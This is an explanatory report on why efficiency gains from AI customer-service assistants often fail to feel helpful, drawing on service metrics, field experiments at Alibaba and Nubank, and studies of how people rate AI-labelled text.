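# Why efficiency gains from AI assistants often fail to feel helpful to the people served

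## What counts as efficient service, and what counts as helpful service?

Many shops, banks, benefits offices and health services now use AI assistants to handle some of the large number of requests they receive. These programs take a request in ordinary language, reply to it and sometimes act on it. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), estimated that about 37% of the US population dealt with a bank's chatbot in 2022. An assistant lets the operator (the company or agency that deploys it) answer more people, sooner, for less money. Whether the recipient (the person who came for help) feels helped is a separate question, and the evidence on it conflicts.

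Qualtrics, in *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025), reported that nearly one in five consumers who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, almost four times the rate for AI use in general. Clark (2026), in *Forget Handle Time*, describes a Salesforce survey in which customer satisfaction improved more than any other measure after companies deployed AI agents. Qualtrics sells tools for measuring customer experience and Salesforce sells AI agents, so each result suits its publisher. Their respondents also differed, since Qualtrics surveyed consumers and Salesforce surveyed the businesses that serve them.

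### One refund, two accounts

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a customer returns a coat to an online shop, and two weeks after the parcel arrives, her $80 refund still hasn't reached her account. She asks about it in the shop's chat window. The assistant replies in two seconds, quoting the policy that refunds take up to ten working days from receipt of the parcel. She already knows the policy and is asking because the ten days are up, so she closes the window without learning where her refund is.

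The shop's records show this as a good contact because it began at once, lasted three minutes and never reached a human worker. Whether it also counts as solved depends on the shop's rule, which may come with its software. Intercom, which sells an assistant called Fin, charges operators $0.99 per "outcome". One kind of outcome is a resolution, which Intercom counts when the customer confirms that the answer helped, or when she leaves after an answer without asking for anything more. After 24 hours of silence, the resolution is "assumed". Intercom states on its pricing page that this rule covers a frustrated customer who just leaves. However, it does not charge if she asks for a person, or if the software detects her frustration and passes her on, and it cancels the charge if she later returns to the same conversation.

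She does not return to the chat. The next morning she phones, works through a menu, waits eleven minutes and explains everything again. The worker finds that a fraud-screening program had held the refund for a manual check that nobody made, and releases the money. It took her two contacts and a good deal of irritation to solve one problem, but the shop may count both contacts as resolved, because a phone call does not reopen a chat. A user of Intercom's forum raised this point in August 2026, in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*.

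The CFPB published a similar, real complaint. A bank customer disputed a transaction through a chat service and was promised conditional credit within 48 hours. The following week there was no credit, and the dispute was "nowhere to be found". A second chat agent confirmed that the first had never opened the dispute, and made the same promise. Two days later the customer was explaining the problem to a third agent. (The complaint doesn't make clear whether these agents were people or software.) The first two chats could each pass for a success if judged separately.

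### What each measure counts

| Measure | What it counts | Who supplies the figure | The refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of answer | Average wait before the operator answers | Phone or chat system | Two seconds by chat, eleven minutes by phone |
| Handle time | How long one contact lasts from the operator's side | Phone or chat system | Three minutes for the chat |
| Containment (deflection) | Share of contacts that end without reaching a human worker | Phone or chat system | The chat counts, the call does not |
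| Cost per contact | Operating cost divided by number of contacts | Operator's accounts | The chat lowers it |
| Resolution | Whether anyone or anything in fact solved the problem | A worker, a survey or a software rule | Possibly recorded twice, true once |
| Repeat contact | Whether the recipient comes back about the same problem within a set period, often seven days | Contact logs | Missed, unless the shop links chats to calls |
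| Satisfaction score | A rating, usually from 1 to 5, after a contact | Recipients who choose to respond | None given |

Average speed of answer covers only answered calls, so it leaves out people who hang up, as Michalec explains for the phone-software company CloudTalk. Operators therefore also track the abandonment rate, the share of callers who hang up before being answered. The US General Services Administration's *How to Measure Contact Center Performance* (2019) recommends answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds and keeping abandonment to no more than 3%. SQM Group's *Call Center Industry Operational Benchmarking Data* (2021) reports worse actual performance, with an average wait of 75 seconds and 6% of callers giving up, after 156 seconds on average. Including those callers would raise the average wait only to about 80 seconds. The effect of leaving them out is therefore small at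 a typical call centre, but it grows with the share who give up.

Handle time is the length of the conversation plus the worker's wrap-up afterwards. In SQM Group's benchmark, that is 341 seconds of talk and 83 of wrap-up. It leaves out the time spent in the queue and everything the recipient did before and after. *The Metrics of Contact Center Productivity*, from the trade organisation ICMI, notes that the largest call centres can save huge sums by cutting 10 or 15 seconds per contact. But workers under pressure to be brief may rush callers off the phone with the problem unsolved, a known danger that TechTarget describes in its guide to such measures.

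Operators care about containment mainly because of cost. ICMI gives the example of a bank that spends $6 million a year on one million calls answered by workers, or $6 per contact. If a phone menu handles another million calls at no extra expense, cost per contact falls to $3, although the bank's total spending hasn't changed. If 200,000 of the menu's callers then got nowhere and tried the menu again, contacts would rise to 2.2 million and cost per contact would fall to about $2.73, even though the bank had solved no more problems. ICMI's example also assumes that calls ending in the menu were resolved, but containment measures only where a call ended.

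Resolution is the measure closest to what the recipient came for, but the operator can seldom observe it directly. ICMI's *The Link Between Customer Satisfaction and First Contact Resolution* describes two usual ways to measure the share of problems solved at the first attempt. Either the worker ticks a box at the end, which calls for periodic audits, or the operator surveys the customer. Fin's assumed resolution is another method, which infers resolution from the customer's silence. ICMI also prefers a "net" version of the figure, which leaves out contacts that no frontline worker could have solved. This is fair to the workers, but it would also exclude a refund stuck behind a fraud screen that they have no power to lift.

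Repeat contact is one check on whether service helped, since a person whose problem persists will often come back. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, a field experiment at Alibaba, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) track repeat contact over seven days. The measure does not distinguish people who got help from people who gave up, and it depends on the operator recognising the same person and the same problem. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), an Intercom customer called assumed resolution "not a very safe indicator" and asked for a report that would also count people who open a new conversation.

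Satisfaction scores do come from recipients, but only from some of them: customers rated 17% of the chats in the Alibaba data. Some operators use a net promoter score instead, which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, define as the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the worker minus the percentage who would not. Timing is a weakness of both. A recipient who hears that her refund is on its way may give five stars that afternoon and learn a week later that it was not. Scores also depend on who gets which cases. Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, an account of assistants at the digital bank Nubank, point out that an operator can usually raise satisfaction by sending hard cases and frustrated people straight to human workers, at the price of a lower self-service rate. (That rate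 is Nubank's relative of containment, but it is meant to count only needs that automated channels resolve.)

### Three uses of AI

The refund could have met AI at three points, and findings about one of them do not carry over to the others.

A support worker on the phone may have a tool that follows the conversation and suggests what to say. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied such a tool among 5,179 support workers, who resolved 14% more issues per hour with it. The workers remained responsible for each conversation and could ignore the suggestions. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) covers a similar tool at Alibaba. With these tools, the customer still deals with a person throughout, and that person can catch a bad suggestion before it does harm.

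The recipient dealt directly with the assistant in the chat window, and no one checked for useless answers before she saw them. She had to recognize a useless answer herself and find another way to get help. The usual safeguard is escalation, the transfer of a contact from the assistant to a human worker.

The fraud screen is a different kind of system, one that sorts or decides cases. These systems choose which claims need a closer look, which callers go to which queue, or how urgently a patient needs care. Recipients may never learn that the system exists, which makes its mistakes hard to contest. Governments use AI in several of these ways. The OECD (2025), the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, examined 200 government use cases, including chatbots that answer citizens' queries and help with forms. A single product can also combine two roles, such as an AI medical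 assistant that asks about symptoms and then assigns a level of urgency.

### From phone menus to agents

Automated service is much older than language models. By 1964 IBM was selling equipment that let a caller query a mainframe from a telephone keypad, and phone menus later became the standard first point of contact at large organisations. According to the CFPB, banks adopted them to route calls and cut costs. Scripted chatbots applied the same approach to text, using a decision tree or a list of keywords to select from a fixed set of replies. Capital One launched its text-message chatbot, Eno, in 2017, and Bank of America followed with Erica in 2018. These programs could report a balance or lock a card. Customers whose requests fell outside the script tended to get stuck repeating the same exchanges, which the CFPB's report calls "doom loops".

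Large language models, which generate text from patterns learned in very large collections of writing, removed the need to guess the right keyword. They did not by themselves give an assistant the ability to act. An assistant that can only talk will explain the refund policy more smoothly than a menu does, but it can't issue the refund.

More recently, AI assistants have begun to act on requests as well as answer them. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) describes agents that look up the company's records, apply its policies and then change those records by issuing a refund, cancelling an order or moving a booking. An agent's error can now go beyond a wrong reply, such as when it cancels an order that the customer wanted to keep. The paper singles out requests with a fallback, such as an exchange if the item is in stock and a refund otherwise, as cases where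 an agent can miss half of the instruction.

Nubank's experience suggests that an assistant may be much more helpful when it can act on a request. Gupta and colleagues began with an assistant for "Where is my card?" enquiries that could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer. Later versions could track the delivery and reissue the card. The net promoter score rose by 37 points and the self-service rate by 29. The later versions also had better procedures and a way of detecting frustration, so the new abilities don't account for all of the gains, but the result shows speed, automation and satisfaction improving together. Gartner (2026), a consultancy that surveyed 3,566 customers, reports that many company chatbots still mainly answer questions, and that their use has not grown since 2022.

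### Four explanations for the gap

There are four main possible explanations for why efficient service so often falls short on felt helpfulness, the recipient's own judgement of whether the service helped. More than one can be true of the same operator, but they have different implications for what better models would change.

The simplest explanation is that the systems are not yet good enough. The CFPB found chatbots useful for basic enquiries but less useful as problems became more complex. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the failures that customer-service tasks naturally bring out in agents: wrong information, policy violations, incomplete transactions and misread requests. Nubank's assistant also did worse on harder work, scoring 1.1 points below expert human workers in card management and 23.6 points below them in debt management, the hardest of its five uses.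 The comparison is not like for like, since the humans also receive the cases that the assistant hands over. If weak systems fully explain the gap, it will close as models improve, starting with simple requests. The people served may be slow to notice, though, because only 27% of the customers in Gartner's (2026) survey would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

Operators may also have reason to save money at the recipient's expense. Banks introduced chatbots in large part to reduce the cost of human workers, according to the CFPB, which cites an estimated saving of $0.70 per interaction. In another survey, Gartner (2026) found that 31% of service leaders had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027. In the refund case, if the customer gives up, the shop saves the cost of a phone call and keeps the $80. A better model doesn't remove that motive, which is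 strongest where the recipient cannot take her business elsewhere. Whether operators actually save money is less certain, since only 24% of service leaders told Gartner that they could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI.

A more charitable explanation is that the operator means to help but misreads its own figures. Feinberg, Kim and colleagues (2000), in *Operational determinants of caller satisfaction in the call center*, tested the usual call-centre measures against callers' satisfaction and found that only closure on first contact and abandonment had a significant influence, and that both influences were weak. Governments often lack such figures altogether. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*, 10 of 36 member countries report any measurement of the impact of their AI uses, and 8 have mechanisms for citizens' feedback or complaints. Unlike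 an operator whose aim is to cut costs, one that was merely misinformed will change the assistant once it learns that many of its "resolved" chats solved nothing.

Finally, people may want something from help that a machine does not give, such as sympathy or the sense that somebody has taken responsibility for the outcome. In Gartner's customer survey, 87% called access to a human worker essential when companies use generative AI in customer service. But they may want that access for a practical reason, because at many companies only a human worker can issue a refund. The same customers were about three times as likely to have turned to an outside AI tool as to the company's own chatbot during their latest service problem, so a general distaste for machines seems an unlikely explanation. To separate the emotional explanation from the practical one, researchers would need to compare people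 who get the same outcome equally fast, some from a person and some from a program.

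## Does faster service leave people more satisfied?

Field experiments do not cleanly separate those two explanations, but they do show how satisfaction changes when AI speeds up real service. It rose slightly in some experiments, stayed flat in others, and fell in one by Wang and colleagues at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. The Alibaba experiment carries the most weight here because the AI dealt with customers itself, and because workers were randomly assigned to the group whose customers could interact with it.

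### An AI agent at Alibaba

Taobao, Alibaba's main marketplace, has about 38,000 support workers, who earn a fee for each customer chat they handle. Before Alibaba introduced an AI agent, a rule-based chatbot sorted enquiries and passed on whatever it couldn't solve. The agent, developed in May 2024, runs on a large language model. It identifies the problem, asks follow-up questions and carries out the remedy prescribed by the company's standard procedures, which human workers also follow. Alibaba limited the agent to standardised problems, more than half of them about payments, and assigned each of its chats a human supervisor who could step in.

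The experiment covered 647 workers. For the first two weeks of August 2024, humans handled every chat. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the agent on the chats it could take and answered the rest themselves, while the other 345 carried on as before. Together they handled 680,676 chats. The researchers compared how each group's results changed between the two periods. This comparison cancels out lasting differences between workers and anything that affected everyone at once, such as a sale.

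According to the paper, the average duration of chats that the agent could take fell by 16.8%. Customers' ratings of those chats fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale, where the average for all chats was 3.57. Both figures include the chats in which a supervisor stepped in.

The effect on repeat contact is less certain. At Taobao, 43% of chats lead to another contact about the same problem within seven days. In chats open to the agent, the rate rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant, and the data fit anything from a slight fall to a rise of about five points. Repeating the analysis by hour instead of by day gave a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. The agent probably solved no more problems than the workers did, and it may have solved slightly fewer.

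Customers rated only 17% of the chats. That share was about the same for both groups of workers, which makes it less likely that the AI merely changed who responded. But this comparison covers all chats, and only 5.8% of them were open to the agent, so a change among the customers in those chats could easily go undetected.

### When a human took over

The agent finished only 35% of its chats alone. Two programs monitored its chats, one for requests beyond its abilities and one for frustration, and either could escalate a chat to the supervisor. Supervisors could also take over on their own judgement. To see how each kind of chat turned out, Wang and colleagues paired 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish. They matched the pairs on factors including the type of problem, the worker's record, the customer's history and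 the tone of the customer's first message.

| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter (48%) | No clear change | 0.858 lower |
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 19.1% longer (21%) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 40.8% longer (50%) | 6.0 points higher | 0.928 lower |
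| Escalation by the supervisor | 12.3% | 9.5% longer (10%) | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.524 lower |

The paper reads its duration figures straight off a logarithmic scale. This works well for small effects but not for large ones, so the table adds the exact conversion in brackets. The chats that the agent finished alone were about half as long as their human equivalents, which is a large saving but less than 64.6% suggests. (For the overall reduction of 16.8%, the conversion makes little difference, giving 15.5%.)

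In technical escalations, a worker took over because the customer had asked for something the AI agent couldn't do. These chats took longer than if a human had handled them throughout, but they ended with the same ratings and the same chance of a repeat contact. Starting with an AI therefore does not by itself lower a customer's rating.

A chat in the paper's appendix shows what a worker can add. A customer who had paid 653 for an order asked why only 598 had been refunded. The AI agent checked the refund and replied that it had gone through and there was no issue. The worker who took over found that the customer had not claimed a service fee, and refunded the rest. The agent had answered a question about the refund's status, but the customer was asking about the missing money.

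Emotional escalations took the longest and had the largest drop in ratings, and more of these customers came back with the same problem. When supervisors stepped in on their own initiative, ratings still fell, but by less, and repeat contact may have declined.

The researchers attribute the difference to timing. Supervisors and the technical monitor stepped in much earlier than the frustration monitor, which tended to react late in a chat, when the customer was already angry. The researchers suggest that workers by then saw little hope of recovery and put in less effort, an explanation that Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, also gave in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. Workers sent 8.9 messages on average after an emotional escalation, against about 10 after the other kinds. A language model rated the workers as proactive in 44% of these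 chats, compared with 57% of the others, based on the transcripts, though they showed as much empathy as usual.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it because it did not randomize the timing. The drop in effort is modest, and some of the differences the paper cites, such as slower replies, are within the margin of error. A worker who arrives late may also send fewer messages because the agent has already tried the obvious remedies.

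The comparisons between kinds of escalation are also limited because matching can only account for what the researchers could observe at the outset. A chat counts as an emotional escalation because the customer became frustrated, but the chat it was matched with only began in a similar way. Some of these customers would have become frustrated with a human too, so the agent's true effect is probably smaller than 0.928 points. The bias probably runs the other way for chats that the agent finished alone. Neither the monitors nor the supervisor saw a reason to step in during these chats, while their matches include chats that went badly, so the drop of 0.858 may be an underestimate.

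Chats that the agent finished alone, with no escalation, also account for about two-thirds of the total loss. This estimate weights each group's drop by its share of chats, which gives an average drop of about 0.45 points, close to the main result. Handling escalated chats better would therefore leave most of the loss in place.

Since these customers were no more likely to come back, Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent solved their problems about as well as a person would, but that they disliked how it communicated. That is possible, though some of them may have given up. The researchers did not test the effect of style separately, as experiments that change only the label on a reply can do.

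### The customers who stayed with humans

Workers who supervised the agent gave better service in the chats they still handled themselves, which became 1.8% shorter and were rated 0.091 points higher. The researchers attribute this to closer attention. Taobao's workers typically juggle about three chats at once, and those with the agent switched away from a chat slightly less often, so they were absent for about six fewer seconds per chat. Pay may also have contributed, since the paper describes a quality bonus for these chats and mentions none for the chats open to the agent.

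Across all chats, duration fell by 3.2% and ratings did not change significantly. But one group of customers had a noticeably worse experience, while a much larger group had a slightly better one. An operator that looked only at the totals would miss this and conclude that service had become faster without getting worse for its customers.

That balance depends on the agent handling only a small share of the chats. If both effects stayed the same as it took on more, the average rating would start to fall once its share passed about 18%. The effects might well change, since workers with fewer chats could give each one even more attention, or the company could employ fewer workers. Either way, we can infer little from the flat average about a service in which AI handles most of the contacts.

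### AI that advises a worker

Earlier in 2024, Alibaba had tested AI to assist workers on the same platform. The four-week trial, reported in *Generative AI in Action*, involved 5,940 workers in their first year on the job. About half, chosen at random, got a tool that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

Access to the tool shortened chats by only 1.1%, yet ratings rose by 0.042 points. Workers used the suggestions in about a fifth of their chats, and using them raised ratings by an estimated 0.184 points. The share of customers who came back within three days did not change. The paper's explanation is that the tool helped workers understand and reply to customers sooner but gave them no new remedies to offer, because Alibaba's procedures did not change.

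When the AI spoke to customers, chats became much shorter and ratings fell, but when it advised a worker, chats became barely any shorter and ratings rose a little. The two experiments are not exactly comparable, because the advice tool covered after-sales problems such as returns and repairs, while the AI that spoke to customers mostly dealt with payments. Neither version reduced repeat contact.

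Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a larger gain in speed but no gain in surveyed satisfaction. They studied workers who gave technical support to small businesses on behalf of a large American software company, which introduced its advice tool mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The revised study estimates that workers solved 15% more problems per hour with the tool, slightly above the earlier estimate. Chats, which had averaged 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. The company's net promoter score, already high at 80, changed by only 0.12 points. Apart from a small pilot, workers did not get the tool at random, but the results were similar when the researchers used the date a worker's whole team started, which managers could less easily base on individual performance.

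Customers' messages did become more positive during the chats, by 0.18 points on a scale from −1 to 1, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats. The AI company had trained its tool to favour empathetic replies, which may explain why customers were more pleasant to the workers without being any more satisfied afterwards. An operator could therefore report either an improvement or no change from the same chats, depending on whether it analysed the messages or the surveys.

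In both studies the effect depended heavily on the worker. At Alibaba, access to the tool raised ratings by 0.812 points for the fifth of workers who had scored lowest before the trial, and lowered them by 0.283 for the top fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found small declines in resolution and satisfaction among the most skilled workers. They think the tool's suggestions may have distracted these workers or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. *Generative AI in Action* points to multitasking. The tool saved top workers time at the start of a chat, but they seem to have spent that time in other customers' chats. Their replies came 9% more slowly, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes.

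### Where advice did not help

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises an experiment in which Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas followed 138 support workers through more than 250,000 conversations over a year. The company switched on an AI tool for its workers on many different dates, and the researchers' *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* describe a check on whether the timing was effectively random. With the tool, workers replied 22% faster and sent more messages, with more information and empathy. For brand-new workers, the estimated reduction in response time was about 70%.

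How much customers' mood improved depended on why they had contacted the company. When they wanted to cancel a subscription, the tool helped workers find out why and suggest an alternative, and the tone of customers' messages improved noticeably. The tone barely improved for repeat complaints, even though replies were faster. Those complaints came from recurring faults in the company's operations, such as delivery problems, which support workers could not fix however well the tool phrased the apology.

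Speed did harm in one situation. Some customers had first dealt with a fully automated chatbot that failed to help them. If the human who took over then replied very quickly, they suspected that they were still talking to a bot, and their mood suffered. Slower replies improved it. For these customers a short wait was a sign that a person had read their message. (An operator that tracked only response times would count the slower replies as worse service.)

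The study measured mood from the text of customers' messages, so it does not show whether customers would have given higher ratings afterwards. This is a real limitation because mood and ratings diverged considerably in the software company's support chats.

### Operators that report rising satisfaction

The Alibaba agent dates from 2024, and language models have improved greatly since. The best field results for a newer system come from Nubank, where Gupta and colleagues tested five customer-facing agents on live traffic. Net promoter scores rose for all five, by 4.5 to 40 points over earlier versions, and the self-service rate rose for four. In one test, an agent for card deliveries did better with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.1, once its developers had added an explicit instruction to look up the customer's data before replying.

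These large improvements show that customers can become more satisfied while a company automates more of its service. They do not contradict Alibaba's result, because Alibaba compared an agent with a human worker, while Nubank compared new agents with its own older software. All five new agents still scored below Nubank's expert human workers.

Nubank also took the measurements itself, using surveys sent right after the contact, and scored the agents and the human experts separately. A customer who became annoyed with the agent and then reached a person may therefore not have counted against the agent. This could inflate the agents' scores, but it can't easily explain the whole rise, since fewer customers needed a person than before in most of the tests.

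Other reports of rising satisfaction rest on weaker evidence. Salesforce reported that satisfaction was the most improved measure, based on a survey of 3,075 customer service workers in March and April 2026. The workers ranked the measures that had improved, so the survey does not show how much satisfaction rose or whether customers would agree. The workers may also misjudge their customers' views, since 65% said their customers fully trusted AI, while a consumer survey that Salesforce quotes found that 44% of consumers trust AI to handle their service needs.

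In 2024 the payments company Klarna replaced most of its customer service representatives with AI, according to the Tuck School of Business. In May 2025 its chief executive said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began hiring freelance service workers, although it kept its general policy of not replacing employees who left. His view that quality fell is one executive's judgement, without customer data, but it deserves some weight because he had been a leading advocate of replacing human work with AI.

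### When speed and satisfaction move together

Speed alone is a poor guide to how satisfied customers will be. At Alibaba, the quickest chats had some of the largest drops in ratings, while technical escalations took about a fifth longer with no drop in ratings. Where the saved time comes from and what happens to it seem to matter more.

Customers gain when AI gets them an answer sooner and the answer is at least as good as before. Nubank's customers, for example, could get a replacement card without waiting to be transferred to a worker. Inexperienced workers with an advice tool also reached the right diagnosis sooner. At Alibaba, workers used some of the time saved elsewhere to concentrate on customers in the chats left to humans, so those customers gained too.

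Faster service does not leave customers more satisfied when a conversation is short because it omits something they wanted, or when whoever is answering cannot fix the cause of the problem. The same is true when the saved time goes to other customers, as seems to have happened with Alibaba's best workers, and when an earlier failure has made people suspicious of a quick reply.

A more capable model would help with only some of these problems. It should need fewer technical escalations, and it might identify sooner that a customer is asking about missing money rather than the status of a refund. It would not repair a delivery network or have the authority to offer a remedy that company policy rules out. Lu told Tuck that the systems are improving but are still far from automating customer service completely.

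The low ratings of chats that the AI agent finished alone are the hardest result to extrapolate, because repeat contact did not visibly increase. If customers were reacting to clumsy language, newer models may already have closed much of the gap in ratings. If many customers had given up, better language could make the chats more pleasant without getting anyone their money back. Alibaba could find out by repeating the experiment with a current model and asking a random sample of customers a week later whether their problem had been solved.

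## Do people dislike the machine, or the service it gives?

Customers may rate an AI agent poorly because its replies are worse than a person's, or because they know or guess that no person wrote them. A better model would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. To separate the two causes, researchers show people the same text but tell some that a human wrote it and others that an AI did. In most of these experiments, people prefer the AI's text but rate any text lower when it is labeled as AI-written.

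### The same words under different labels

Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), asked participants to describe a complex situation they were facing. Each participant then received a reply from Microsoft's Bing Chat or an untrained person, labelled, sometimes falsely, as coming from an AI or a human. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. Wakslak told USC (2024), her university, that the two effects were similar in size and essentially cancelled out. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) point out in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that when the labels were true, participants felt equally heard by either source.

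Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues found the same penalty in nine studies with over 6,000 participants, summarised in Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). People rated the same kind of AI-generated message as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought it came from a human. Even when a message was labelled as human, participants found it less empathic the more they suspected that its author had used AI to edit it, according to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026).

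Both of those projects dealt with emotional support. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) tested messages closer to ordinary service. It surveyed 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system in late 2023. They read invented exchanges in which a patient asked a doctor about a prescription refill, a side effect or a scan that might show cancer. Doctors wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which doctors then checked. Each reply named a human author, an AI author or no author.

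On a five-point scale, patients were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies, and 0.13 points less satisfied when the label named an AI instead of a human. The AI's replies also scored 0.43 points higher on how cared for patients felt. The researchers expected the label to matter more when the subject was serious, but found no clear sign that it did. Replies without a label scored about the same as those with a human label, perhaps because patients assumed that a person had written them.

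Crediting both a human and an AI did not soften the penalty in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024). The researchers gave 1,050 people medical advice and changed only the stated author. Readers rated advice from "human + AI" no higher than advice from an AI alone. Both scored about 0.27 standard deviations below the human label for empathy and slightly further below it for reliability, which are small differences. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand. However, when Cavalier and colleagues asked patients to rank five ways of disclosing AI, the most popular mentioned both, describing a message from the doctor "with the support of automated tools".

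Later experiments have mostly confirmed the pattern. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (2025), Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall took 65 questions from an online medical forum and showed 1,454 people either a doctor's answer or ChatGPT's, again with true and false labels. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments on advice to a friend facing a break-up.

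| Experiment | People | What they rated, out of 5 | Effect of AI-written text | Effect of AI label instead of human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalier and colleagues | 1,455 | Satisfaction with a reply to a patient | 0.30 higher | 0.13 lower |
| Ruben and colleagues | 1,454 | Empathy of a reply to a medical question | 1.02 higher | 0.30 lower |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | 641 | Quality of relationship advice | 0.44 higher | 0.17 lower, not significant |
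| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | 500 | Quality of relationship advice | 0.59 higher | 0.31 lower |

Festor and colleagues conclude that there is only limited evidence of a bias against AI, but their results look more like a small bias than none. In the first experiment, people gave lower average ratings under the AI label on all four qualities they judged, whoever had written the text. Almost a third of the original participants could not correctly recall their instructions afterwards, so the label may have been too easy to miss. When the researchers repeated the label on every page of the second experiment, the lower rating for overall quality became statistically significant.

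The penalty may also depend on what people want from a text. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which an AI label did not make arguments about public policy any less persuasive. People may care less about who wrote a text when weighing an argument than when looking for sympathy or medical advice.

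In every experiment in the table, the advantage of the AI's text was larger than the penalty for its label. This doesn't mean customers would prefer an AI to a support worker. Some of the human replies were weak. Ruben's assistants, for example, judged the doctors' forum answers to be far more hurried than ChatGPT's. But Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that readers rated an AI as more compassionate than trained crisis responders, so weak human replies don't fully explain the AI's advantage. More importantly, participants only had to read the replies, not rely on them to solve a problem.

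If the penalty is about the same size in a shop's chat window, it can explain only part of the 0.858-point drop for chats that Alibaba's agent finished alone. This suggests that much of the drop came from the service itself, though the comparison is rough because people with money at stake may react more strongly than people reading an example.

### When people choose the machine

Most of these experiments assigned people a reply, but Wenger and colleagues let them choose between a human and an AI, both truthfully labeled. In three studies, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died. In a fourth, they described events from their own lives. Across the four studies, they chose the human 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathic and said those replies made them feel more heard.

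The size of the AI's lead depended on which human replies it was compared with. On a seven-point scale for feeling heard, the AI scored 0.84 points higher than replies by undergraduate research assistants, but only 0.21 higher than replies that researchers had selected for quality. The AI also did not reliably beat good human writers on authenticity or on how connected people felt to the responder. People who chose a human may therefore have had a sensible reason that the main ratings did not capture.

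In other situations, it helps that no person is involved. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies, with 3,341 people in total, of how people respond to support after minor unpleasant experiences, such as a rude remark. People were less afraid of being judged when the support came from an AI, and felt better as a result. The paper also cites earlier work in which people disclosed sensitive information more willingly to a virtual interviewer than to a real one. The same might hold for someone asking about unpaid bills or an embarrassing symptom, but the six studies covered only minor slights and measured only immediate reactions.

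People also use AI because it is available at any hour. The psychologist Desmond Ong said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, "I can text an AI at 2 a.m." Yet Festor and colleagues report that participants in Rubin's research accepted a significantly longer wait for a human reply even though they could have had an AI's at once. But a customer whose card stops working at night may be unable to reach a person until morning, and an adequate AI is much better for her than no help until then.

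### An AI that interviews job applicants

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest test with real consequences. A company that recruits for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent introduced itself as an AI and used the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants knew that a human recruiter would review every interview and make the decision.

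Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a person, though the company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to still be in it a month later. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* that the hired workers were no less productive.

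Applicants interviewed by the AI were about as willing to recommend the company as those interviewed by a person. They gave similar ratings for stress, comfort and the quality of feedback, though they found the AI less natural. Reports of gender discrimination were lower with the AI (3.30%) than with human interviewers (5.98%). This is good evidence that people can be just as satisfied with a machine when it does the same job as a person. The evidence is less clear for people who strongly objected to the AI. Five percent of applicants ended the interview rather than talk to it, and the survey could easily under-represent them. Another 7% of interviews had technical problems.

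When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI. The researchers suggested to Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works, that applicants may have expected it to be fairer, more standardised and more convenient. The choice was probably also partly strategic. Those who chose the AI scored lower on language and analytical tests, and Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi in which applicants choose the interviewer they expect to look stronger with. An applicant could therefore choose the AI without enjoying being interviewed by it.

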